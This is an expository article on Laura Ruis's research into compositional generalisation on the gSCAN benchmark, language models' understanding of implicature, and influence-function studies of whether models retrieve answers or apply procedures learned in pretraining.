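# Laura Ruis on how language models reason and on debate as scalable oversight

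## Who is Laura Ruis, and what did her first research test?

Laura Ruis is a machine-learning researcher who studies how language models reason, what they learn from their training data, and how people might check models that know more than they do. According to her upcarta profile, she did a master's in artificial intelligence at the University of Amsterdam, spent time at Google, New York University and FAIR (Facebook's AI research laboratory), and began a doctorate under Tim Rocktäschel and Edward Grefenstette. At New York University she worked with Brenden Lake, who studies how people and machines learn. She was still a doctoral student at University College London and a researcher at the AI company Cohere in January 2025, when she was the guest on the podcast episode *How Do AI Models Actually Think?* (Metacast, 2025). Her 2026 papers, including *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis,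 2026), list her affiliation as MIT. She did nearly all of her work with collaborators, who share credit for the findings.

Four terms recur throughout that work. Pretraining is the first and largest stage in building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning steps a model writes before its answer. John Pavlus, in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), describes these chains as "streams of synthetic text". They usually improve the answers, and Xu and colleagues note that they also give overseers something to read. This second use is part of scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people or weaker models keep judging correctly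 as the models they supervise grow more capable. Ruis co-authored a 2024 paper on one such method, debate.

In her earliest research, she and her colleagues tested whether small networks could combine familiar words in unfamiliar ways. They trained the networks from scratch on an artificial language and did not use large language models.

### Why a random test set is not enough

Systematic generalisation means handling combinations that never appeared in training, when each of their parts did. People do it constantly. In *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*, Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020) give the example of someone who knows how to walk cautiously and can therefore infer how to cycle cautiously through a busy crossing, although cycling takes quite different movements.

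The usual test of a trained network cannot detect this ability. Researchers hold back a random share of their data, train the network on the rest, and measure its accuracy on the share they held back. Because the split is random, a combination such as "cycle cautiously" that appears in the test set almost certainly appeared in training too. The network can then pass by learning the phrase as a unit, without learning what "cautiously" means. To measure systematic generalisation, researchers have to remove every instance of a chosen combination from the training data, keep plenty of examples of each part, and test on that combination alone.

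### The gSCAN benchmark

The 2020 paper uses that approach in a small artificial world. Its benchmark, gSCAN, extends SCAN, a 2018 benchmark by Lake and Marco Baroni in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into strings of actions. SCAN's commands come without any surroundings, so each command always has the same translation. The "g" in gSCAN stands for "grounded" because each command comes with a grid, usually six cells by six, and the right actions depend on what the grid contains.

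An agent stands somewhere on the grid among circles, squares and cylinders in four colours and four sizes. The network receives a symbolic description of the scene and a command to walk to, push or pull an object, sometimes with an adverb. It must output a sequence of actions, each of which is walk, push, pull, stay, turn left or turn right. Adverbs change the whole sequence. "Cautiously" means looking to both sides before every step, "while spinning" means making a full turn before every step, "hesitantly" means pausing after each step, and "while zigzagging" means taking a staircase path instead of one long leg followed by another. Objects of the two larger sizes are heavy and need two pushes per cell. "Small" is relative, so whenever a command uses it, the scene includes a larger object of the same shape.

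The training set for most of the tests has 367,933 examples. An answer counts only if the entire action sequence is correct. The baseline used a standard design for its time, in which one recurrent network reads the command, a convolutional network reads the grid, and a second recurrent network outputs the actions while attending to both.

| Test | What the training data leave out | Baseline accuracy |
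|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing; only the layout of the grid is new | 97.7% |
| Yellow squares | Any phrase that names a yellow square by its colour | 55.0% |
| Red squares | Red squares as the target (they appear in the background) | 23.5% |
| Novel direction | Targets to the south-west of the agent | 0.0% |
| Relativity | "Small" for a circle of size 2 | 35.0% |
| Class inference | "Push" with a square of size 3, which is heavy | 92.5% |
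| New adverb | All but one example of "cautiously" | 0.0% |
| Adverb to verb | "Pull" together with "while spinning" | 22.7% |
| Length | Action sequences of more than 15 steps (separate training set) | 2.1% |

The same trained networks scored 97.7% on the random test and 0.0% on novel direction. Every command in the random test had appeared in training, with more than 170 different grids on average, so the high score shows that the networks could follow instructions, but not that they had learned what each word means separately.

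The south-west failure is odd because training included walks west, south and in every other direction. An agent facing east can reach a south-western target by turning left twice, walking, turning left again and walking. The network's attention usually fell on the correct cell, but the agent typically walked all the way along one axis and then failed to turn. It ended in the right row or column 63% of the time and never produced a correct sequence.

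Some of the baseline's middling scores make it look better than it was. On the relativity test it got about 53% when the command also named a colour, but those scenes always had exactly two circles of that colour, so guessing between them would have done about as well. Its 55% average on the yellow-square test had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points over three training runs, so it doesn't describe a typical network. Only class inference looks like a real success. The networks had learned from pulling the size-3 square, and from pushing other large objects, that it takes two pushes to move that square one cell.

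The adverb-to-verb test is the easiest one to work through by hand. Take the command "pull a green circle while spinning". Suppose the circle is light and lies one cell ahead of the agent, and that one pull brings it back against the wall. Without the adverb, the answer is

*walk, pull.*

"While spinning" puts a full turn, which is four left turns, before each movement. The answer becomes

*left, left, left, left, walk, left, left, left, left, pull.*

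The training data contain 68,700 examples with "pull" and 66,229 with "while spinning", but none with both. The spinning examples all use "walk" or "push". A network that had learned "while spinning" as a general rule about movement would have no trouble with commands that combine it with "pull". The baseline got fewer than a quarter of these commands right, and did worse as the required sequence grew longer, even though no sequence was longer than those in training.

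Ruis and colleagues also tried good-enough compositional data augmentation, a method devised by their co-author Jacob Andreas that had done well on the original SCAN. It finds phrases that occur in similar surroundings and swaps them to make new training examples. This raised accuracy on red squares from 23.5% to 78.8%, because that test requires swapping "circle" for "square". It improved no other test, and it cut accuracy on the random one to 87.6%. In a grounded world, two words can appear in the same position and still require entirely different actions. They concluded that methods built for SCAN had largely relied on peculiarities of that benchmark.

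### What a transformer solved, and what it did not

Eighteen months later, much of the table was out of date. In *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) trained a general-purpose transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Their version passed information in both directions between the command and the grid. It scored 99% or more on the yellow squares, red squares, relativity and class inference tests, and beat several systems designed specifically for the benchmark.

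The transformer still did badly on three tests. It got 0% on novel direction, 0% on "cautiously" from one example, and 22% on "pull" with "while spinning", about the same as the 2020 baseline. Qiu and colleagues then checked only where the agent finished, not how it got there. It stopped on the correct cell in 98% of the "cautiously" tests and 88% of the spinning ones. So the transformer could find the object but could not apply a familiar manner of moving to a verb it had not been paired with, which is a difficulty with language that has little to do with the grid.

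Even the solved tests required far more data than a person would need. Accuracy on most of them dropped sharply when the training set was cut below about 40% of its full size, even though the language had fewer than twenty words and phrases.

### Modules and invented adverbs

Ruis and Lake (2022) studied the two adverb tests in *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, where they tried two remedies, separately and together.

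One was to split the network into four modules. For "push a circle cautiously", the perception module outputs where the agent is, which way it faces and where the circle is. The navigation module turns those positions into a route, such as *turn left, walk, walk, turn left, walk*. The interaction module adds the pushes. The transformation module then rewrites the whole sequence to fit the adverb, here by inserting a look to each side before every movement. Ruis and Lake trained each module separately, with correct inputs, and chained the modules only at test time.

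The other remedy was to add training data with invented adverbs. They wrote a small grammar in which every adverb is a set of rewriting rules. For example, "cautiously" replaces each *walk* with *turn left, turn right, turn right, turn left, walk*. Sampling more rules from the grammar let them invent new adverbs, including some that send the agent on small detours, and they added 150 to the original four. In the modular system, only the transformation module trained on the added adverbs.

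| Test | Baseline | Modules only | Extra adverbs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cautiously" from five examples | 1% | 11% | 76% | 80% |
| "Pull" with "while spinning" | 19% | 26% | 25% | 77% |
| Yellow squares | 30% | 60% | 23% | 60% |
| Red squares | 30% | 32% | 10% | 32% |
| Novel direction | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Relativity | 37% | 49% | 31% | 49% |
| Class inference | 95% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

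On both adverb tests this was far above the best earlier results, which were 10% and 34%. For "cautiously", nearly all of the gain came from the extra adverbs, and the modules added a few points. For "pull while spinning", the extra adverbs and the modules helped much only when combined, and results still varied widely between training runs (the standard deviation was 27 points). The extra adverbs also made the undivided network worse on most of the other tests. Ruis and Lake suggest that this is because the new examples have the same gaps as the old ones (yellow squares, for example, are still never referred to by their colour), so adding more of them strengthens the bias. Scores on novel direction stayed at zero throughout, and the modular system scored well below the transformer on red squares and relativity.

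Ruis and Lake then tested which of the 150 adverbs mattered. They trained the system with just one added adverb, which meant looking right and then left before each movement, the mirror image of "cautiously". That adverb alone produced almost the entire improvement on the "cautiously" test. A large set of adverbs, none resembling "cautiously", barely helped on that test but helped more than the full 150 on the spinning test. Ruis and Lake take this to mean that the quality of the added experience matters more than the quantity, and that the models may be relying on "nearest-neighbor-style reasoning", in which they handle a new adverb by adapting the most similar one from their training.

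The 80% score is less impressive than it looks. The authors acknowledge that their augmented data gave them an advantage over earlier methods, and they designed the grammar behind that data by hand, knowing the rules that governed the test adverbs. The experiment shows what kind of training data is enough for a network to generalise in this setting, but leaves open how a network could do so without someone supplying data so close to the answer.

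### When nobody can check the training data

These conclusions all depend on the researchers' control over the training data. The gSCAN team generated every training example, so they could verify that "pull" and "while spinning" never appeared together. Ruis and Lake could add one adverb and observe the effect.

Researchers lose that control when a model is pretrained on most of the web. A question that seems new to the researcher who wrote it may already be online with its answer, or a close variant may be, and the mirror-image adverb shows how much one close variant can help a network. Inventing the test material helps only partly. For *Programming by Backprop*, which Ruis co-authored, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) wanted programs that were new to a language model, so they made three ciphers by altering well-known ones. They could still only "assume" that the altered ciphers were absent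 from the pretraining data.

Ruis faced this condition in her later research, both when she studied whether language models understand implied meaning and when she tried to trace their answers back to particular training documents. If a model correctly answers a question that may not be new to it, did it work out the answer or recall it?

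## Can language models work out what a speaker implies?

Ruis had earlier studied how small networks handle artificial commands. In 2022 she and five colleagues tested whether large pretrained language models could understand implied answers in ordinary English conversation. In one example, Esther asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and Juan answers "I wore gloves," which implies that he didn't.

An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the first influential account of implicature in 1975. He proposed that people in conversation assume each other to be cooperative, which means giving enough information, not saying what they believe to be false, staying relevant and being clear. Juan's remark about gloves doesn't literally answer Esther's question about fingerprints. But she assumes it is relevant, and because she knows that gloves prevent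 fingerprints, which neither of them mentioned, she concludes that he means no.

Speakers can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves, but not an entailment, which must be true if the sentence is true. "I wore gloves" entails that Juan wore something. It does not entail that he left no fingerprints, because he could add "but one of them tore, so yes."

Some implicatures need little context. If Esther asks "You know all these people?" and Juan replies "Some", he implies that he doesn't know all of them, and "some" usually implies "not all" in other contexts too. Grice called these implicatures generalised. Particularised implicatures depend on the situation. When the question is whether Juan will stay for a nightcap, "I've gotta get up early" means no, but the same reply would mean something else after a different question.

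### Scoring an implied yes or no

The full study is Ruis, Khan and colleagues' *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2023). Its test items come from a collection of dialogues that Elizabeth Jasmi George and Radhika Mamidi published in 2020. Korde and Resnik, who repeated the study in *On the Dangers of Naïve Replication* (2025), report that George and Mamidi drew on film scripts and on practice questions for an English-language exam. In 718 of the dialogues, the reply implies a plain yes or no. Ruis and colleagues used 600 of these as the test and the other 118 as solved examples in prompts.

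They turned each test item into two texts that differ only in the last word. One reads: Esther asked "Did you leave fingerprints?" and Juan responded "I wore gloves", which means no. The other ends in "yes". If *c* stands for everything before the last word, the model's probability for the first text is

*P(c) × P(no | c)*

and its probability for the second is

*P(c) × P(yes | c).*

The factor *P(c)* is the same in both, so the comparison depends only on whether the model gives "no" or "yes" the higher probability as the next word. Guessing scores 50%. The rule is lenient, because a model that gave "no" 3%, "yes" 2% and other words the remaining 95% would pass. OpenAI did not provide these probabilities for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the team told those two models to output only "yes" or "no" and scored their answers.

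Because wording can affect a model's answers, the team used six prompt templates and averaged the results. Three are sentences like the one above, and three list the question, the response and its meaning under separate headings.

Twenty native English speakers supplied the human baseline. Each judged 150 items, so every item had five judgements. They agreed with the dataset's answers 86.2% of the time on average, and the best individual score was 92%. Some of the disagreement came from errors in the dataset. On 30 items, at most one of the five people chose the official answer, and Ruis and colleagues judged 18 of those answers to be wrong. One of the wrong answers was that "I'm drowning in work" means the speaker isn't busy.

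### The effect of fine-tuning

The team sorted the models into four categories by how their developers had trained them. The table gives the range within each category. Each model family is represented by the size that did best with five examples.

| Training | Models | No examples | Five examples | Five examples with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | GPT-3, OPT and six other families | 51.3–61.0% | 53.3–68.7% | 60.3% (GPT-3), 64.7% (Cohere); others not tried |
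| Fine-tuned on dialogue | BlenderBot | 53.4% | 53.3% | Not tried |
| One instruction per benchmark | T0, Flan-T5 | 55.6–60.8% | 47.0–61.7% | Not tried |
| One instruction per example | Five OpenAI models, Cohere-command | 60.2–81.8% | 73.9–82.0% | 67.3–86.5% |

The last two categories both involve instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on tasks phrased as requests. For T0 and Flan-T5, annotators wrote one instruction for a whole dataset, so thousands of film reviews might all come with the same request to decide whether the review is positive. In tuning "at the example level", every training example has its own instruction, so one might ask for a summary of a letter and the next for a recipe. Ruis and colleagues concluded that example-level tuning is important for understanding implicature, and suggested that it helps because the tasks are varied.

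GPT-4 had the top score in every column, and with chain of thought it matched the human average. The improvement was greatest on particularised implicatures, which depend on context. GPT-4 got 72.0% of these right when given thirty solved examples and 81.6% when given five with the reasoning written out, compared with 83.2% for people. In one item, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told "You can't rely on it," which implies that there is one. GPT-4 got this wrong with all six prompt templates when it answered directly, but right with five of the six when it wrote out its reasoning first.

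The prompts gave GPT-4 a good deal of help, though. The researchers wrote the five worked examples by hand, and these repeatedly state Grice's idea that the reply must be relevant because the speaker is a cooperative conversational partner. The human-level score shows that GPT-4 could apply this method to new dialogues once it had been shown how, but not that it could find the method unprompted. Chain of thought also didn't help every model. It lowered the score of text-davinci-001, an older OpenAI model, from 74.5% to 67.3%.

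### From "not communicators" to "Goldilocks"

The first version of the paper, from October 2022, had the blunter title *Large Language Models Are Not Zero-Shot Communicators*. "Zero-shot" means without solved examples in the prompt. In a blog post about that version, Ruis described a communicator as someone who can infer hidden implications from shared history, common sense and the speaker's beliefs. An OpenAI model answered "Have you seen my phone?" with "Yes, I have seen your phone," which is fluent but misses that the speaker wants to know where the phone is.

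At that point the best zero-shot score was 72.3%, and the best score with thirty examples was 80.6%. Both came from OpenAI models, which the paper described as fine-tuned "with an unknown method". Bigger models were mostly no better. For example, GPT-3 scored slightly higher with 1.3 billion parameters than with 175 billion. The team therefore thought scale alone was unlikely to improve scores much. They suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning explained its models' lead, but could not check this.

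The revision added newer OpenAI models, including GPT-4, whose zero-shot score of 81.8% made the old title hard to defend. It also added Cohere-command, which let the authors name the fourth category. The claim about scale became softer, because some purely pretrained families improved with size when prompts included solved examples. The authors now wrote that the ability might emerge from pretraining at a much larger scale. They estimated that GPT-3 would need 642 billion parameters to match people and Cohere-command only 125 billion, but they did so by extending a straight line from two model sizes, which is weak evidence for such a forecast.

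### How secure is the explanation?

OpenAI had not published how it trained its models, so something else they had in common could explain their scores, as Ruis and colleagues acknowledge. Their best evidence comes from two Cohere models with 52 billion parameters each, one of which is the other with example-level instruction tuning added. With five examples in the prompt, the tuned model scored 75.4% and the untuned one 65.1%. With no examples, the gap was less than two percentage points.

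That pair compares tuning with no tuning, so it doesn't test the more specific claim that individual instructions work better than shared ones. The evidence for that claim is indirect. With no examples, a Cohere-command model with 6 billion parameters beat the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 by 66.3% to 60.8%. Size doesn't explain the difference, but the two models also started from different pretrained models and trained on different data. A proper test would fine-tune one model twice on the same tasks, changing only the instructions. Ruis and colleagues left controlled experiments to future work. The study gives good evidence that some fine-tuning helps a great deal, but weaker evidence about which part of the fine-tuning is responsible.

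It is also unclear whether fine-tuning taught the models to make the inference or made an existing ability easier to bring out. Cohere-command rose from 60.2% to 72.8% when the prompt included one solved example, and Ruis and her co-authors doubt that one example could teach a model to understand implicature. They think it mainly clarified that the answer should be yes or no. To check, they gave the solved examples random answers, and the fine-tuned models did about as well as with correct ones. Two purely pretrained models lost four to five points with five such examples, so for them the content of the examples mattered too.

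Google's PaLM, which had no fine-tuning, is harder to reconcile with the view that pretraining isn't enough. On a trimmed version of the same dataset in the benchmark collection BIG-bench, it scored 64.4% with no examples and 91.7% with two. Ruis and colleagues' human judges scored 92.8% on the items the two tests share. Ruis and colleagues object that BIG-bench removed ambiguous dialogues. Their own test includes 189 of these, on which people scored only 71.9%. That is a fair reason to distrust the exact figure, but the remaining items are still implicatures, and if one example is too few to teach the skill, two probably are as well. A later commentary, *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), takes a similar view of pretrained models in general, saying they have "enormous latent knowledge" of language and the world but "make lousy conversationalists" until someone fine-tunes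 them.

### What a yes or no leaves out

Many implicatures convey more than a yes or no. Ruis and colleagues imagine Esther asking to borrow a stapler and Juan replying, "Here's the key to my office." He implies that she can borrow the stapler, that it is in his office and that the office is locked. A model could work out that the answer is yes but miss the other two implications.

The score also depends heavily on how the researchers pose the question. In a small experiment, they showed text-davinci-002 two versions of a dialogue, one ending in "yes" and one in "no", and asked which was coherent. It scored between 49% and 59% with no examples, depending on the answer format, compared with 71% on the original test. The model may have a separate difficulty with multiple-choice questions. Even so, giving the right word a higher probability is a weaker achievement than picking out the right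 interpretation when asked.

Korde and Resnik propose a test closer to Grice's definition. The sentence "Actually, I left some" contradicts "No, I left none", but after "I wore gloves" it only cancels an implicature. A model that distinguishes implying from stating should assign the sentence a much lower probability after "No, I left none" than after "I wore gloves". They could not run this test on the leading models because the companies selling them do not give researchers the necessary probabilities.

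### Newer models

The scores from 2022 and 2023 are out of date. Korde and Resnik ran the same 600-item test on later models, scoring the text each model generated.

| Model | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4o | 83.1% | 83.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.6% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 84.2% | 84.9% |
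| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 60.9% | 69.9% |

Most of these models come within a few points of the human average without any chain of thought, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet exceeds it. That model dates from October 2024, and far more capable ones have since replaced it. We can't learn much about them from this test, because some of the official answers are wrong, which leaves little room for improvement above 89%. Korde and Resnik found other doubtful items. In one dialogue, the question is whether a parent has found another school, and the official answer is that "We're still shopping around" means yes. In another, the reply is "All the time, sir", which answers the question outright without implying anything.

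They also found that a prompt's wording can easily distort the result. With three of the original templates, Cohere's Command R+ scored about 1% because it continued the text without answering yes or no. Adding "with yes or no" to the instruction raised its score to about 79%. Comparing probabilities, as Ruis and colleagues did for most of their models, avoids this problem.

Other studies cover more kinds of implicature. In *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2023) used small sets of expert-chosen multiple-choice questions on several kinds of non-literal meaning, and their best model often came close to human performance. In *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, Kang (2026) gave 20 people and four models 36 short items on sarcasm, numbers, "some" and three kinds of roundabout phrasing.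 People scored 92.1%, GPT-4o-mini 86.1% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 80.6%. On the items with an implied meaning, people scored 89.8%, GPT-4o-mini 81% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 66.7%.

Both models were perfect on "some" and on numbers, and weakest on sentences such as "Carolyn had the ability to paint the board", which is meant to suggest that she didn't paint it, though Kang concedes that it could also leave the matter open. Two older models, GPT-Neo and RoBERTa, scored 44.4% and 55.6% when Kang compared probabilities, and Kang concludes that this way of scoring fails to capture the ability to work out what a speaker implies. The models' training is at least as likely an explanation, because neither had instruction tuning and the tuned OpenAI models in the Goldilocks study scored above 70% with probability scoring.

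Memorisation could inflate the newer scores. Korde and Resnik point out that film scripts are online. Ruis and colleagues also posted the test items and their answers online in 2022. For their revision, they gave GPT-4 only Esther's question, without Juan's reply, and it scored 48.9% with no examples and 53.7% with five, about what guessing would give. If it had memorised which answer goes with which question, it should have scored higher. That result covers only the 2023 version of GPT-4, and Korde and Resnik did not repeat the check on the later models.

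## Do language models retrieve answers or apply procedures?

Suppose a model correctly answers (7 − 4) × 7. It may have memorised "7 − 4 = 3" and "3 × 7 = 21" during training and combined them. Recalling an answer or its parts is called retrieval. Or the model may have learned how to subtract and multiply from many calculations, and applied that to these numbers. That would be procedural knowledge, which is knowledge of how to carry out a type of task.

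We can't tell from a test score whether a model retrieved its answers or applied a procedure when nobody can keep the test questions out of the training data. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, therefore estimated which pretraining documents had shaped a model's answers. If models retrieve, each answer should depend heavily on a few documents that contain it, and these documents should differ from question to question. If models apply procedures, the same documents should help with many questions of one type, though each document should contribute only a little and need not contain the answer.

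In the blog post she published with Mozes and colleagues about the paper, Ruis writes that she expected to find models relying on answers they had already seen. "To my surprise, we find the opposite of what I thought," she adds.

### Estimating the influence of one document

The direct way to measure a document's effect is to remove it from the training data, retrain the model and compare the two models' answers. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. An influence function estimates the result without retraining:

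*influence = −(gradient of f) × (inverse Hessian) × (gradient of the document's loss)*

Here *f* is the quantity being explained, in this case the log-probability that the model gives to a particular answer. Its gradient is how fast it changes with each of the model's parameters. The document's loss measures how badly the model predicts the document. The formula has a minus sign because training moves the parameters against the gradient of that loss. The Hessian describes the curvature of the loss over all the training data. Where the loss curves sharply, even a small change to a parameter would noticeably raise the loss on the other documents, so adding one document can barely move it.

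Take a model with a single parameter. Let the gradient of *f* be 0.5, the Hessian 2 and the document's gradient −0.4. Adding the document moves the parameter by 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.2. Each unit of movement raises the log-probability by 0.5, so the influence is

*−0.5 × ½ × (−0.4) = 0.1.*

An increase of 0.1 in log-probability makes the answer about 10% more likely.

To compare answers of different lengths, the team divided each score by the answer's information content, which is the negative natural log of its probability, measured in nats. An answer with a probability of about 1.8% contains 4 nats, and the document in the example would score 0.1 ÷ 4 = 0.025 per nat.

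For a model with billions of parameters, the exact Hessian is too large to compute. Ruis and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which Roger Grosse and colleagues had adapted to large language models in 2023. It treats the network's layers as independent and approximates each layer's curvature with two much smaller matrices, one describing the signals entering the layer and the other the gradients coming back through it. Even so, the larger model required estimates of about 320 billion numbers.

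### Eighty questions and five million documents

The study examined two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Ranking every pretraining document for a single question would have taken about as much compute as pretraining, so the team sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, spread evenly over training.

Each model answered 40 factual questions, half of them correctly, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions came from tasks on which the model had scored at least 80%. Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, and the larger solved linear equations such as 5*x* + 21 = 91. The models wrote out a chain of thought, and the influence scores cover all of it.

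Each model also answered 20 control questions that looked similar but needed no recall or calculation. One reads, "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" Another describes the tallest mountain on the planet Zog, then asks for its name and height.

### The same documents help with the same kind of problem

The team first checked whether a document that helps with one question also helps with another. For each pair of questions, they correlated the scores of all 5 million documents. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean they are unrelated.

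| Pair of questions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same reasoning task, identical layout, different numbers | 0.89 |
| Same reasoning task, different layout | 0.55 |
| Two reasoning controls with similar layout | 0.38 |
| A slope question and a control | 0.20 |
| Two linear-equation questions (average) | 0.16 |
| Two factual questions (average) | 0.06 (7B), 0.03 (35B) |

The top four rows are single examples from the blog post. They show that layout accounts for part of the correlation, as the authors acknowledge, but not all of it, because the controls with similar layouts correlate much less than the reasoning questions do. The average for linear equations is low. The authors suggest the model had not learned this task robustly, since it reached 80% only when the unknown was called *x* and had a positive value.

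Documents that helped with one type of reasoning generally did not help with another. This suggests that the models learn procedures for narrow tasks, such as finding slopes, but it does not show a general ability to reason. Such generalisation is more modest than the kind Ruis tested in gSCAN, where networks had to combine familiar words in new ways.

Individual documents also mattered less for reasoning questions than for factual ones. Their total influence per nat of information in the answer was usually lower, and it varied less from question to question. Ruis and her coauthors attribute the greater variation among factual questions to chance, because a factual answer depends on a few specific documents that a random sample may or may not include.

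### Searching for the answers

If models retrieve the steps of a calculation, those steps should appear in the most influential documents. The team searched the top 500 documents for each question, using keywords and a larger Cohere model, and checked the hits by hand. For reasoning questions, they counted an answer as found even if its steps were spread across documents, with "7 − 4 = 3" in one and "3 × 7 = 21" in another.

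Ruis and colleagues found the answers to 55% of the factual questions in influential documents for the 7B model, and 30% for the 35B model. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and 0%. Their blog post says these are percentages of the questions that the models got right. The 7.4% amounts to two questions. For one of them, the document containing "5 − 3 = 2" was also among the ten most influential for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so it was probably influential for some reason other than that calculation. The gap between 55% and 30% is weak evidence about the effect of model size, because the larger model was asked more obscure questions, such as when the Beinecke Library opened.

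To check whether the sums were missing from the sample, the team searched part of it and found individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500. This is good evidence that the model had seen some of the steps without relying on them much. They found only three such steps for slopes and linear equations, so the absence of answers is less informative for those tasks.

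What did rank high for the slope questions was instructions for finding a slope. One document was a JavaScript function containing the formula

*m = (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1),*

and another was a multiple-choice exam question about the same formula. Documents like these appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

The models did not always follow the procedure correctly. For the points (93, 28) and (74, 47), the 7B model correctly divided 19 by −19. Its output then included an unnecessary step of multiplying by −1, but the sign did not change, so the final slope of −1 was still right. Ruis writes in the blog post that models without tools "clearly don't do formal reasoning" in the sense of applying programs to variables. Her January 2025 interview on Machine Learning Street Talk also covered formal and approximate reasoning,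 according to Metacast's list of its contents.

### Does code teach reasoning?

Code was overrepresented among the influential documents for reasoning. The question-and-answer site StackExchange supplied about ten times as many of these documents as its share of the training data would predict, and other code sources supplied about twice as many. But code was also overrepresented at the bottom of the rankings, among documents that made the answers less likely. The control questions, which need no reasoning, showed similar patterns. The rankings therefore show that code strongly affects this kind of text, but not that adding code makes a model better at reasoning.

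Training models with and without code is a better test. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, did this with a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens, keeping the total amount of training fixed. Adding standalone programs improved programming but lowered overall performance on mathematical benchmarks by 14.38%, with most of the loss on hard problems. They argue that the gains others had credited to code come from texts that mix code or mathematics with explanation. This fits the StackExchange result fairly well, because StackExchange pages usually explain the code they contain.

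*Procedural Pretraining* also supports the value of procedural data, but in a more abstract setting. Researchers began training models on sequences generated by simple algorithms, such as balanced brackets. With these sequences as just 0.1% of the data, models of up to 1.3 billion parameters reached the same loss on ordinary text after training on 55% as much of that text. Bracket sequences don't explain how to solve any particular problem, so this benefit differs from the one a page about slopes might provide.

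### Objections to the 2024 study

The sample is the most serious limitation, as Ruis and colleagues recognise. Models might depend on rare documents that the sample missed, in which case the study would have ranked only the unimportant ones. They reply that the top documents are plainly relevant, that scores correlate strongly within tasks, and that the controls do not show the same pattern. They also think it very unlikely that a model would need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. That last point is persuasive for arithmetic, but less so for harder tasks.

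For the larger model, the top documents accounted for a greater share of the total influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones, although the total was smaller for reasoning. This was unexpected, since retrieving facts would seem to produce the opposite pattern. Ruis and her coauthors suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over more documents. They also say the result may be noise, since the top document for the reasoning question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to that question.

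The calculation also covered only the feed-forward layers and left out attention, the part of the network that moves information between words. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) found that middle attention layers gave better influence estimates than the embedding layers that earlier work had recommended. This suggests that leaving out attention could matter, but it doesn't show that the 2024 rankings were wrong, because Vitel and Chhabra were detecting corrupted examples in fine-tuning data and used simpler estimates than EK-FAC.

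The team also omitted fine-tuning data, ranking only pretraining documents even though the models that wrote the answers had been through supervised fine-tuning. They cite earlier findings that fine-tuning mainly strengthens abilities a model already has. Later work suggests that the choice of fine-tuning examples can still matter. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* applied influence functions to fine-tuning and found that difficult mathematics examples helped with both mathematics and code. Changing the mix of examples accordingly raised one model's accuracy on AIME24 competition problems from 10% to 20%.

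### How reliable are influence estimates?

All of the 2024 findings depend on the influence scores being roughly accurate. Ruis and colleagues tested this by retraining, but only on fine-tuning data, because doing the same for pretraining would have taken far too much compute. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then repeated the process without the 2,000 that EK-FAC rated most influential. Accuracy was 38%, compared with 57% when they removed 2,000 examples at random.

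The formula predicts the effect of retraining only under conditions that large networks don't meet, such as a loss with a single well-defined minimum. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) explains that for neural networks the scores instead approximate the proximal Bregman response function, which is roughly how the trained model would shift if one document counted for more while the model stayed close to its current state. Ruis and her co-authors note the same point in their paper.

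In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested the estimates on pretraining data, using models small enough to retrain. They removed all the sentences they could identify as containing a fact or a grammatical pattern and trained a second model without them. For the questions that only the model trained on all the data got right, they checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences.

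On average, they did. For grammar, the share of the top ten sentences containing the right pattern varied widely by pattern, reaching 86% at most. For facts such as Paris being the capital of France, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both names, and at most 26% did in models trained on Wikipedia. In one analysis of the Wikipedia model, about two-thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the 2024 study did not verify that its influential documents had the property that mattered.

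If influence functions often miss the documents that teach a fact, they may also miss those that teach a sum, so finding no answers among the top documents in the 2024 comparison doesn't prove that the model never used them. The contrast between 55% and 7.4% is harder to dismiss, because the same method produced both figures. It could still mislead if the method finds distinctive names such as "Mount Everest" more easily than common numbers such as 3 and 21. The models in the 2026 test were also much smaller than Command R, and each training run used a single random seed.

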